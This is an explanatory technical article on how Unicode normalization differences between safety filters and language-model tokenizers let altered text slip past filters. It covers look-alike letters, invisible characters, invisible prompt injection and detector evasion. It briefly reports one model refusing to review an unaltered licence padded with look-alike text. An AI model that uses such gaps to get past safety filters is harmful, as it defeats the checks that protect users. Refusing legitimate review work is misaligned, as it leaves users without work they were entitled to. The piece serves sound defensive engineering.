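# Unicode normalization gaps between safety filters and language model tokenizers

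## How text reaches a filter and a language model

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character in nearly all the world's writing systems, and it often allows more than one way to store the same visible word. For example, one program may save "café" as four characters, ending in a single é, while another may save it as five, ending in a plain e and a separate accent that the font draws on top of the e. The two versions look the same on screen, but a program that compares them number by number finds a mismatch at the fourth position and treats them as different words.

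Inconsistent handling of Unicode characters is a nuisance in a search box, but it matters more when a safety filter (a rule or classifier that decides whether text may reach a model or a user) stands in front of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents. Both receive the same message, but each first prepares the text in its own way and can treat some Unicode characters differently. The filter may therefore check a different text from the one the model processes.

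### From characters to model input

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, which the standard writes in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+", so the letter a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. A glyph is the shape that a font draws for a character or a sequence of characters. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, deals with code points and leaves glyphs to font makers. Code points and glyphs do not correspond one to one. An Arabic letter changes its glyph with its position in the word, an f and an i may share one glyph, and the letter o has separate code points in the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek scripts although most fonts draw all three alike. The Unicode Consortium gave the three separate code points because they belong to different scripts and because many older encodings already distinguished them.

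By contrast, the standard defines the two versions of "café" as equivalent. Software should display and interpret them alike, and neither is the correct one. A program still has to make them match, and normalization does this by rewriting equivalent character sequences as one agreed sequence. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes the four standard forms that this sequence can take.

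Plenty of software skips normalization, sometimes on purpose. The W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a working draft from the body that sets web standards, recommends that programs compare identifiers and markup code point by code point, without normalizing them, because normalizing takes computing time and can change what a text means. The draft also notes that, as a result, strings users expect to match will sometimes fail to match. Tests on ordinary English messages rarely reveal whether a program normalizes, because plain ASCII text, the 128 characters that cover unaccented English, is the same in every normalization form.

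Programs usually exchange text as bytes, which are units of eight bits. Nearly all websites use the UTF-8 encoding to turn code points into bytes. UTF-8 uses one byte for an ASCII character, two for é or a Cyrillic letter, three for a Hindi letter or a common Chinese character, and four for most emoji.

Most language models process text as tokens, units that are often parts of words, rather than as single characters or bytes. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the number to look up a vector (a list of numerical values) in a table, and the resulting sequence of vectors is its input. This input does not include the shapes of the letters, and it carries information about spelling only where training has built it into the vectors.

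Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build the vocabulary. It began as a data compression technique, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Many later tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead, so that no input falls outside the vocabulary. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. Likewise, *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) found that most characters merged into one unit while rare ones remained split. A single character can take up to four tokens, as *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) points out.

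An invented vocabulary can show how "café" is tokenized. Tokens 0 to 255 are the single bytes, and training on French menus has added four merges: the two bytes of é (token 256), "ca" (257), "caf" (258) and "café" (259).

| Stage | Ready-made é | e plus separate accent |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | café | café |
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |
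| Tokens | café | caf, e, byte CC, byte 81 |
| Token numbers | 259 | 258, 101, 204, 129 |

The left-hand version becomes one token, which appeared many times in the model's training data. The right-hand version breaks into four, because the merge that produces "café" needs the bytes C3 A9 and this string does not contain them. The accent becomes two tokens, neither of which encodes a character. Real tokenizers can also split a character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) prints a line of Sanskrit in which a real tokenizer makes its first cut inside the first letter. A production vocabulary may well include a token for the accent, and the number of pieces varies between tokenizers, but any unfamiliar character in the middle of a familiar word can break it up in this way.

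To test how much altered text confuses a model, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models that were identical except for their tokenizers. They asked the models very easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, in clean form and with realistic alterations. Look-alike letters in English reduced accuracy by an average of 11 percent relative to the clean questions. Stray zero-width characters, which occupy no space on screen, reduced it by 24 percent in Farsi but made practically no difference in Chinese. Decorative Unicode lettering caused the largest drop, at 53 percent.

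These were small models, of about a billion parameters, though the team found much larger ones only modestly more robust. The low figure is the one that should worry anyone who runs a filter, because a model that loses a ninth of its accuracy still answers most questions correctly, while an exact comparison fails on one changed code point.

### What each kind of filter reads

The simplest filter is a word list. A program searches the message for listed terms by comparing code points, usually after converting everything to lower case and perhaps tidying the spaces. It also normalizes the text if its author thought to include that step. Without normalization, matching can fail even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Kazakh, for example, has Cyrillic letters of its own, and inconsistent encoding of them can break string matching. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a collection of 5,717 Kazakh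 prompts for testing the safety of language models, normalized its text before removing duplicates.

A regular expression is a pattern that can match more than one string, such as both "color" and "colour". It is applied to the same text as a word list and tolerates more variation, but only the variation written into the pattern. The same pattern can also match different text in different software libraries, because some libraries work on code points and others on raw bytes, and "any letter" may mean only ASCII letters or all Unicode letters.

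A small classifier is trained on labelled examples to score text as harmful or harmless. It reads tokens produced by its own tokenizer, which may differ from that of the model it protects. Many tokenizers also rewrite text before they split it into tokens, and this rewriting can include Unicode normalization (*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). The classifier may therefore score a version of the message that lacks the original's accents, capitals or invisible characters.

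Such a rewriting step can also disappear without anyone noticing. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Portuguese language model whose tokenizer normalized and lowercased all text during training. When the developers converted the model to another file format, the new tokenizer had no normalizer. The model scored 25.0 on a Portuguese word-prediction test, and restoring the step raised the same model's score to 45.3. Capital letters probably account for much of the loss, since the model was trained only on lowercase text, so the 20-point gap does not measure Unicode handling alone. The mistake made the model look weak. The same fault would make a safety classifier look weak, and its owner might retrain it when the fault lay in a configuration file.

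The remaining kind of filter is a judge, a second language model that receives the message together with a policy and decides whether the message complies. It also reads tokens, so sharing a tokenizer with the protected model removes the most obvious source of disagreement. The two models can still receive different text if the application strips characters from the message before sending it to one and sends the original to the other.

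Filters check replies as well as requests, and replies often arrive in a stream, a few tokens at a time. Firestone and colleagues proved that turning tokens back into text piece by piece can give a different result from converting the whole reply at once. When a character's bytes are split across two tokens, a converter that handles each token separately replaces the incomplete character with U+FFFD (often displayed as a question mark in a black diamond). Several widely used programs for running language models, including vLLM and SGLang, had this bug. A filter reading an affected stream would have judged text with some of its characters missing.

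### The normalization gap

A person reading a message sees glyphs. The filter works on its processed text, meaning the characters or tokens that remain after its own preparation, and the model works on the tokens that its own tokenizer produces. The normalization gap is a difference between the text a filter checks and the text a model acts on, caused by different handling of Unicode. A person usually has to investigate the gap, but glyphs are poor evidence because different encodings can look identical, as both versions of "café" do in a log.

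Suppose a company doesn't want its office assistant to discuss the staff café until opening day, so it adds the four-character version of "café" to a filter's word list. An employee's laptop sends the five-character version. The filter does not normalize the text, so it finds no match and lets the question through. If the model's tokenizer combines letters and accents before splitting the text, the model receives the token that the list was meant to catch. Even without that step, the model may well be able to answer from the pieces of the word it receives.

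This is a miss, which means the filter let through text it should have stopped. In safety work, that text is harmful. A false alarm occurs when a filter flags harmless text, and the same gap can cause one when the filter converts more than the model does. The W3C shows that the stronger normalization forms can destroy meaning with the example of 8½, which they turn into what reads as 81/2. A filter that flags unusually large orders might extract 81 from a request for 8½ metres of cloth, while the model, which uses the original characters, would get the right amount.

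Three kinds of characters cause most of the problems. Look-alike characters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic o, are easily mistaken for one another. Invisible characters normally draw nothing, though many affect how neighboring characters join or break across lines. Direction controls are invisible characters that change the order in which text is displayed. Languages such as Arabic and Hebrew need them when they share a line with English.

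Normalization does not eliminate these because it merges only sequences that Unicode has declared equivalent, and the Latin and Cyrillic o are not equivalent, however similar they look. *Stringalign* (2026), a tool for scoring automatic transcription, defines such pairs as characters that no normalization form maps to the same code point. Two components that apply the same normalization form can still produce different text if only one of them also strips invisible characters or maps look-alikes to a common letter. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends testing that the tokenizers used for safety checks and for production treat all three families the same way.

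The stakes are higher when the model reads text that its user did not write. Prompt injection is text in a model's input meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions. For example, a web page that a user asks an assistant to summarize might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. Filters often screen for this. The user might also notice the sentence, but not if it is written in invisible characters. The remaining protection then depends on whether the filter's preparation keeps everything that the model's tokenizer will pass on.

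Flagging every unusual character would reduce a filter's misses, but the false alarms would mostly affect people who write in languages other than English. Persian, for example, uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, in the normal spelling of everyday words.

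## Finding out what each component reads

A message may pass through a dozen programs between the user and the model, and any of them can change it. A web form may trim spaces, a database may normalize accents, and a program that extracts text from an uploaded PDF determines which code points to output. The first step in closing a normalization gap is therefore to list every component that handles the text and record what each one converts or deletes.

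### Taking the inventory

The list follows the text from where it enters the system to the model, then back to the user as a reply. It should include programs that people rarely think of as text processing, such as the logging system and the serving engine, which loads and runs the model. Retrieved web pages and tool call results need their own entries because they may skip the cleaning that the web form applies to typed messages.

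For each component, the engineer notes the software version and configuration file, sends in test text, and records the output as code points. Screenshots and log entries aren't enough, because both versions of "café" look the same in them and the logging software may have normalized the text before saving it. A few harmless strings reveal most differences.

| Test text | What a change in it reveals |
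|---|---|
| "café" with a ready-made é, and again with a separate accent | Conversion to one normalization form |
| "8½ metres" | Conversion to NFKC or NFKD |
| "CAFÉ" | Lowercasing or removal of accents |
| "menu" with a Cyrillic е | Mapping of look-alike characters |
| A Persian word spelled with a zero-width non-joiner | Removal of invisible characters |
| An English line with a Hebrew title between direction controls | Removal of direction controls |
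| "soup of the day" with a tab and a double space | Tidying of spaces |

The engineer then compares the filter's copy of each string with the model's copy. If the copies differ, the engineer can tell from the records which component caused the difference.

A much bigger test takes little compute for components that run locally. Unicode 17.0 has 159,801 characters, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer security problems. A laptop can run them all through a normalizer and list those that change. Testing single characters misses sequences such as an e followed by an accent. For those, the Unicode Consortium publishes a conformance test that gives the correct result in each normalization form for thousands of strings.

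Linguists have tested corpus tools (programs for searching large collections of text) the same way. *Data interference* (2025) compared the tools' counts of look-alike letters with the known counts in a test file. Sketch Engine found 44 of the 45 characters that should have counted as one letter and 35 of the 37 for another. The three missing characters revealed two blocks of Latin letters that the tool did not convert. A test with a single example of each letter would probably have missed the fault.

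Tokenizers need slightly different handling because they output numbers. In the tokenizer library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the normalizer is a separate part, and Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents a function that runs it alone on a string. Running this function is safer than relying on the normalizer's description. The documentation describes the Nmt normalizer as removing control characters, but its example shows a null character between "Hello" and "World" turning into a space. This affects word-list matching, because removing the character would leave one word instead of two.

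Where a library has no such function, the engineer can convert text to tokens and back. If the five-character "café" returns with four characters, the tokenizer has combined the e and the accent. The same test catches text that a tokenizer cannot represent. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older model still used for classification, replaced the whole Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") with a marker for unknown text. A classifier that uses this tokenizer would receive only the marker, with no information about which word it replaced.

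A hosted model may not support either test, but most providers report how many tokens a request used. If a list of accented words uses more tokens when the accents are separate characters than when each accented letter is a single character, the service did not convert both versions to one form before counting. Equal totals are weaker evidence of conversion, because different token sequences can have the same length. Asking the model to repeat its input is a poor test, because the model may correct the spelling in its output.

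### What tokenizers convert before splitting text

OpenAI publishes its tokenizer as a library called tiktoken. The teaching code in tiktoken splits text with a regular expression, turns each piece into UTF-8 bytes and merges the bytes into tokens, without normalizing the text. OpenAI describes the encoding as "reversible and lossless", and a later release, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, repeats the description. Lossless encoding rules out normalization, because a tokenizer that shortened the five-character "café" to four characters could not restore the original. The library does not show whether OpenAI's servers clean text before they tokenize it.

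SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google, lets whoever trains the tokenizer choose how it normalizes text. Its documentation lists five ready-made settings. The default, nmt_nfkc, applies NFKC, which replaces many stylized characters with plain ones, and also tidies spaces. The nfkc setting omits the extra tidying, two others add case folding (roughly, lowercasing), and identity changes nothing. Developers can also write their own rule. Since models that use SentencePiece can normalize text differently, the engineer has to check the rule stored in the model file.

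Meta's Llama 2 shows why. The developer Paul Wood (paultendo) lists it under the identity setting in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface* (2026). The default is nmt_nfkc, so Meta must have changed it.

Most other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also leave characters unchanged. Of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared, ten applied no normalization form. Qwen 3 and Aya applied NFC, which combines letters and accents where it can, and TokenMonster applied NFD, which separates them. Only XGLM, an older multilingual model, applied NFKC. The choice of normalization affected how much decorative lettering reduced accuracy, which fell by 11 percent with XGLM's tokenizer, compared with an average of 53 percent across all fourteen.

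A component specified as doing "no normalization" can still change its input. The multilingual BERT tokenizer applies none of the four Unicode normalization forms, but it removes or converts zero-width characters, which almost all the other tokenizers keep. The "uncased" BERT models also lowercase text and strip accents. BERT matters here because developers often build small classifiers on it or on DeBERTa, a later family of compact models that underlies Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The first DeBERTa used GPT-2's vocabulary, while versions 2 and 3 use SentencePiece, so their normalization rule is in the model file.

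| Tokenizer | Normalization form | Zero-width characters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiktoken (GPT-4o) | None | Kept | OpenAI; Altıntaş and colleagues |
| SentencePiece, default | NFKC, plus tidying of spaces | Needs a test | SentencePiece |
| SentencePiece, identity | None | Kept | SentencePiece |
| Llama 2 | None (identity) | Kept | Wood |
| Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Mistral's Tekken | None | Kept | Altıntaş and colleagues |
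| Qwen 3, Aya | NFC | Kept | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| XGLM | NFKC | Removed or converted | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| Multilingual BERT | None | Removed or converted | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| DeBERTa 2 and 3 | Set in the model file | Needs a test | Model file |
| Claude | Not published | Not published | Wood |

According to Wood, Anthropic has published no details of its tokenizer since Claude 3. Wood guesses that Claude does not normalize Unicode, but an inventory should record this as "unknown" until someone has tested it.

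The table is a starting point, because settings can change between versions. Firestone and colleagues found that eight of ten model families had kept the same type of tokenizer through every generation, but Llama switched from SentencePiece to a tokenizer derived from tiktoken in its third generation. Descriptions can also differ from the software. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the algorithm named in the Gemma 2 paper differs from the one named in Hugging Face's version of the tokenizer.

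A correct configuration file helps only if the serving engine applies it. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM apply the NFC step specified in Qwen's configuration, while llama.cpp and Ollama skip it. The same Qwen model can therefore receive different tokens for the same text on a developer's laptop and on the production server, so the inventory has to cover the production engine.

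### Where the conversion happens

Once the inventory is complete, the order of the components shows which errors to expect. In the earlier café example, the filter's word list contains the four-character "café", and a message arrives with the five-character version.

If the filter normalizes its own copy and the model receives the original, the filter finds the word. The model needs no changes, so this arrangement is easy to add to an existing system. It can cause false alarms when normalization alters harmless text, as with the 8½ metres of cloth. It can also cause misses when the filter deletes something that the model still receives. For example, a filter that strips invisible characters before judging a message cannot judge anything written in them, and most tokenizers in the table pass zero-width characters on to the model.

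The problem is worse if something normalizes the text after the filter, for example when the filter misses the five-character word and the tokenizer then applies NFC. The model then receives the word in its usual form, so it doesn't have to be good at reading unusual text.

Components other than the tokenizer can also change text after the filter has read it. SANS lists best-fit mapping alongside normalization among the Unicode problems that developers often overlook. Best-fit mapping happens when a program converts text to a smaller character set and replaces each missing character with the nearest one available. An old database between the filter and the model could do this even if nobody had asked for normalization. Moving a Qwen model from Ollama to vLLM would also add a conversion after the filter, even if the filter and the model stayed the same.

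In the remaining arrangement, no component normalizes the text. Wood's post calls this "immune to filter bypass". Wood reasons that altered text can get past a filter and still work only if a later step turns it back into ordinary text. Without that step, the model receives the same odd characters as the filter.

The claim of immunity is wrong for any model that reads altered text better than its filter does. A miss occurs only if the filter fails to recognize the text and the model acts on its meaning. Normalization after the filter can help the model do so, but it is unnecessary if the model can work out the meaning from the altered text. Wood's post describes this case earlier, with a keyword filter that finds no match, a tokenizer that passes the characters along unchanged and a model that understands them from context. According to the post, every major tokenizer applies no normalization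 by default. Safety tests on altered prompts have recorded misses in systems without normalization.

Giving the filter and the model the same text is therefore not enough when one reads it better than the other. Wood cites a test by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov in which FinBERT, a small model for financial text, failed to match 99.1 percent of headlines to the right company's shares when the headlines contained look-alike letters. How often a filter will miss something in this arrangement depends on how much better the large model handles the same text.

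### How well models read altered text

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can understand familiar text in unfamiliar tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. The word "cat", normally one token, could also be split into "c" and "at". The researchers split the text of 20 benchmarks either at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters, then gave it to three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters.

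| Model | Score kept with random cuts | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Wood quotes the 93.4 percent as the study's measure of robustness, but that figure is for the best of the three models. Some losses were also much larger than the averages suggest. On a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo 2 fell from 73.9 to 38.1 when it received the text as single characters. The models with the best normal scores were the most robust, which suggests that robustness improves as models do.

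The study also tested understanding separately from answering. Base models, which have not yet had instruction training, produced nonsense when their input was cut into characters. Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 could repeat an oddly cut word correctly 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 92.0 percent for the instruction-trained version. Both versions were then asked which of two words was misspelled, when one was a real misspelling and the other a correct word in unusual tokens. The base version was right 48.2 percent of the time and the instruction-trained version 55.8 percent, which is about chance. Both could recognize the oddly cut words but could not reliably tell them from typos. A model that treats such words as typos and still answers is informally normalizing its input.

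However, Zheng and colleagues changed only where the text was split into tokens. Every code point stayed the same, so the tokens still spelled the original word. Putting a Cyrillic letter in an English word changes the bytes, and the model has to associate that letter with the Latin one it replaces. The study is good evidence that models can reassemble words from fragments, but it did not test altered characters.

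In *The new DDoS* (2026), Wood replaced some letters in three documents with look-alikes and checked whether four models still reported the terms correctly. The documents, all written for the test, were a software licence, a consulting contract and discharge instructions for a heart patient. Wood sent the models more than 130 requests and usually ran each check three or five times. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found all 23 clauses of the licence when Wood changed only letters within it. When Wood added blocks of meaningless look-alike text around the licence, GPT-5.2 still found every clause, but Sonnet refused to review it, even if the licence itself was unaltered. Both models understood every altered word in the consulting contract, including several instances of "not" that would have reversed the meaning if skipped. They also interpreted all 28 instances of "not" in the medical text correctly.

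In the hardest version of the consulting contract, look-alikes replaced 57.5 percent of the lowercase letters. Both models still read the key clause correctly in all three runs, but the contract grew from 881 tokens to 4,567 for GPT-5.2 and from 975 to 5,209 for Sonnet. Customers pay by the token, so processing the document would cost about five times as much.

These results are persuasive for documents like the ones Wood used, but contracts and medical instructions are predictable, and even the hardest version left twelve lowercase letters and all the capitals intact. The five runs used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so they provide much less evidence than five independent tests. Some scores also varied. Sonnet named an average of 26.2 of 30 risk terms in the clean licence, 22.0 after three letter changes and 28.0 after twelve. The dip is probably noise,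 since the score rose with more changes, but noise of that size could hide a small loss. Wood, who also wrote a software package that converts look-alikes, tested reading comprehension, not whether a model would carry out a disguised request that it should refuse.

The token counts may be the most useful part for someone completing an inventory. The increase for Sonnet shows that Anthropic's service did not turn the look-alikes into ordinary letters before counting, a detail Anthropic has not published. Wood also suggests treating an unusually high token count as a warning sign. That could work for a service that handles only English contracts, but it would cause false alarms in a service that handles other languages, because many tokenizers need more tokens for them. ByT5, which works on single bytes, uses 4.40 tokens per word in English and 7.72 in Farsi, according to Altıntaş and colleagues.

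The model's reply is a less reliable warning, because it can look ordinary even when the input has been altered. GPT-5.2 never mentioned the altered letters in the consulting contract while reviewing it, though it identified every kind of substitution when Wood asked about them directly. Sonnet raised the problem unprompted in four of five runs.

### Broken characters in the model's output

A filter on model output may receive bytes that do not form valid text, which rarely happens with typed messages. With the invented vocabulary from the café example, a model could write "caf", then the single-byte token for C3, then the letter s. Byte C3 is the first half of a two-byte character such as é, and s cannot be the second half, so the output is ill-formed UTF-8.

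Firestone and colleagues proved that a model can produce invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself. The model can always generate that token and then stop, or follow it with bytes that don't fit. Training makes this unlikely but not impossible. The proof covers byte-level tokenizers, such as those of OpenAI, Qwen and Llama 3, whose tokens can be any sequence of bytes. It also covers byte-fallback tokenizers, such as those of Gemma and Llama 2, which use whole characters where they can and keep single-byte tokens for rare ones.

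Software that meets ill-formed bytes can stop with an error, drop the bytes or replace them. Stopping can end the whole check. Firestone and colleagues tested SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a set grammar, on 100 requests for an emoji. The old character-based version crashed every time, while a new byte-based version never did. If an output filter crashes, the application should withhold the reply because nothing has checked it.

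Dropping the bytes can change what a text means. If a stray byte falls between "not" and "able", deleting it produces "notable". The Unicode Standard strongly discourages silent deletion for this reason and warns that it is especially dangerous in text that contains program code.

Most tokenizers replace the bytes with U+FFFD, which keeps the two words apart, but a filter can still join them. BERT's standard cleaning step deletes U+FFFD, so a classifier built on BERT would process "notable" while the user's screen showed "not" and "able" with a question mark between them. The inventory should therefore also record how the output filter handles U+FFFD.

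When a reply is streamed, the latest token may end partway through a character, with the rest arriving in a later token. Serving engines usually handle this by keeping the tokens, decoding the most recent ones again whenever a new one arrives, and holding back any text that ends in U+FFFD. A filter should read the text after this step. The method fails if a program decodes two parts of a reply separately and then joins them. Firestone and colleagues lost a character this way when they split a twelve-token Sanskrit word after the fifth token. A filter that checks long replies in sections should therefore decode the whole reply before dividing it. A harmless way to test this is to request a café menu in Hindi with an emoji beside each dish.

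## Choosing a normalization form

When the inventory shows that a filter misses the five-character "café", the obvious fix is to normalize the text before filtering it. The engineer must then choose one of four normalization forms. They differ in which characters they treat as equivalent and in whether they store an accented letter as one code point or several.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two sequences are canonically equivalent when they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. This is true of the two versions of "café", and of a Korean syllable stored whole and the same syllable stored letter by letter. The definition also covers a few duplicate symbols. The ohm, kelvin and angstrom signs have their own code points but are canonically equivalent to the letters Ω, K and Å, which the Unicode Consortium recommends using instead.

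Compatibility equivalence is a weaker relation between characters that represent the same thing but may look or behave differently. Examples include the "ﬁ" ligature (a single code point for a joined f and i), the full-width Latin letters used in Japanese text, superscript digits, circled numbers and the no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space but prevents a line break. The Unicode Consortium warns that such differences can matter in some texts and be only decorative in others.

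### How the forms work

In the names of the forms, D stands for decomposition and C for composition. K stands for compatibility, because C was already taken. NFD and NFC merge only canonically equivalent sequences, while NFKD and NFKC merge compatibility-equivalent ones as well.

The ệ in "tiệm cà phê", Vietnamese for "coffee shop", illustrates the steps. It has a circumflex above and a dot below. Suppose a program stores it as ê (U+00EA) followed by a separate dot (U+0323). Normalization first splits every character as far as possible, giving an e, a circumflex and a dot, then sorts the marks into a fixed order, with the dot before the circumflex. NFD stops here, at U+0065 U+0323 U+0302. NFC recombines them into a single code point, U+1EC7. A custom routine that only joined neighboring characters would fail on this word, because Unicode has no rule for joining ê directly to a dot.

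NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC, except that the splitting also replaces ligatures, superscripts and other compatibility characters with ordinary ones. NFKC doesn't restore the compatibility characters when it recombines. For example, it leaves "office" as six separate letters even though Unicode has a ligature for "ffi".

| Character | Before | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
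| é, ready-made | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| e plus separate accent | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| "ﬁ" ligature | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Full-width Ａ | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+0041 | U+0041 |
| Superscript ⁵ | U+2075 | U+2075 | U+2075 | U+0035 | U+0035 |
| Kelvin sign | U+212A | U+004B | U+004B | U+004B | U+004B |
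| Cyrillic о | U+043E | U+043E | U+043E | U+043E | U+043E |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | U+200C | U+200C | U+200C | U+200C |

### NFC or NFD

Comparing two strings in NFC always gives the same result as comparing them in NFD, so the choice depends on what else the software does with the text. NFC is the better default because most text is already in it. NFC leaves Latin-1 text (the first 256 code points) unchanged, and a program can confirm that a string is in NFC much faster than it can normalize one. According to the Unicode Consortium, W3C specifications also recommend NFC for web content.

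NFD suits a filter that ignores accents, because it splits accents into separate code points that the filter can delete. This helps when people type "cafe" for "café". Deleting accents also merges some unrelated words, so "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) both become "peche".

A filter has to convert its word list to the same normalization form as the messages it checks. NFC is easy to get wrong because it doesn't always produce the shortest sequence of code points. The Hindi word "qalam" ("pen") can begin with the single code point U+0958, but every form, including NFC, splits that letter into two code points. If the list contains U+0958 and only the messages go through NFC, the filter will never find the word.

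Joining strings can also undo normalization. If one piece of text ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a separate accent, both pieces can be in NFC while the combined text is not. A program that normalizes a message in pieces has to normalize it again where the pieces meet.

### What NFKC gains and loses

A filter finds more matches with NFKC than with NFC. Text extracted from a PDF often contains ligatures, so a filter looking for "fish" can miss the word when "fi" is stored as a single character. NFC leaves the ligature in place, while NFKC turns it into f and i. NFKC also converts full-width letters and the mathematical letters used as decoration into ordinary letters, which explains why XGLM's tokenizer handled decorative lettering so much better than the others that Altıntaş and colleagues tested.

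The same conversion can destroy meaning. If a student asks a homework assistant for the value of 2⁵, NFKC changes the expression to 25. Nothing in the converted text marks the 5 as an exponent, so neither a filter nor a model could recover the original question.

Mathematical letters cause a subtler problem. Beeton, Freytag and Sargent (2017), in *Unicode Support for Mathematics*, give the example of a well-known formula from physics:

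ℋ = ∫dτ(ϵE² + μH²)

The script ℋ is the energy of an electromagnetic field, and the plain H is the strength of its magnetic part. If the letters lose their styles, the formula becomes:

H = ∫dτ(ϵE² + μH²)

NFKC replaces mathematical letters with ordinary ones, which can leave a formula with H on both sides, so that a mathematician would take it for an equation to be solved for H. It also turns superscript 2s into ordinary 2s. The Unicode Consortium says that removing such distinctions is "usually not desirable", because they are the reason the mathematical letters have their own code points.

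Documentation that mentions "normalization" without naming a form can hide this risk. For example, Beeton and colleagues write that normalization doesn't change any characters in two blocks of mathematical and letter-like symbols. That is true of NFC and NFD, except for a few characters such as the ohm, kelvin and angstrom signs, but false for NFKC and NFKD.

The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares them to converting text to upper or lower case. A filter can use NFKC the way it uses lowercasing, by searching a converted copy of the message while the model receives the original or an NFC version. The student then gets the right answer, and NFKC can cause errors only in the filter's search.

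Checking both an NFC copy and an NFKC copy reduces that remaining risk. If a rule about large orders matches only in the NFKC copy, as it would for the 8½ metres of cloth, the filter can check the original before blocking anything. This requires some extra logic and a second search, which adds little computation for a word list but more for a classifier that has to score each message twice.

The choice is simpler if the model's tokenizer applies NFKC, as SentencePiece does by default. The model then receives 25 whatever the filter does, so the filter has to check an NFKC copy to evaluate the same text. Later normalization cannot restore the distinctions that NFKC or NFKD removes, so any sequence that includes either form produces compatibility-normalized text, even if it ends with NFC.

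### What no form changes

The last two rows of the table are the same in every column because Unicode declares no equivalent for the Cyrillic о or for most invisible characters. The kelvin sign has a declared equivalent, so it becomes a K. NFKC turns a no-break space into an ordinary space but leaves zero-width characters in place.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a classifier that detects AI-written text and is built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They replaced some letters in machine-written English texts with look-alike characters and measured how many then passed as human-written.

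| Text given to the detector | Machine-written texts that passed as human |
|---|---|
| Original | 0% |
| With look-alike letters | 41% |
| With look-alike letters, after NFKC | 41% |
| With look-alike letters, after a lookup table | 2% |

The lookup table replaced common look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic с and е, with Latin letters before the tokenizer split the text.

The NFKC result should hold for any detector, because if NFKC doesn't change the letters, the detector receives the same text as before. The 2 percent is harder to generalize because it comes from one detector and from English texts, in which a Cyrillic letter is almost always out of place. The same table would damage a Russian message. At its normal setting, the detector also wrongly flagged 76.3 percent of human-written research abstracts as machine-written. A detector that flags so much text can more easily achieve a low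 rate of missed texts, and the experiment did not measure whether the table caused more false alarms.

### How coverage varies by language

English is a poor guide to what each cleaning step does in other languages. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied watermarks across 40 language varieties in 24 scripts, using the same 1,012 sentences in each. These watermarks are hidden marks that show where a text came from, made by swapping look-alike characters into a finished text and inserting invisible characters between its letters. A cleaning step erases part of such a mark, and the characters that remain are the ones the step misses.

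The study measures the mark in bits, so a survival rate of 83 percent doesn't mean that 83 percent of altered characters get through. If a letter has eight interchangeable versions, including itself, the choice among them can carry three bits of hidden information, since 2³ is 8. If a cleaning step merges those eight versions into four, two bits are left, so the survival rate is 67 percent even though half the versions have disappeared.

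Besides normalization, the researchers tested two methods from the Unicode security standard. Mixed-script detection flags words whose characters share no single writing system, and the researchers removed the characters responsible. Skeleton mapping replaces each character with a representative of its look-alike group, so strings that look alike become identical. The averages below cover both swapped and inserted characters.

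| Cleaning step | Average share of the mark that survives |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Mixed-script detection | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Skeleton mapping without removal of invisible characters | 68% |
| NFC plus removal of zero-width characters | 51% |
| Full skeleton mapping | 19% |

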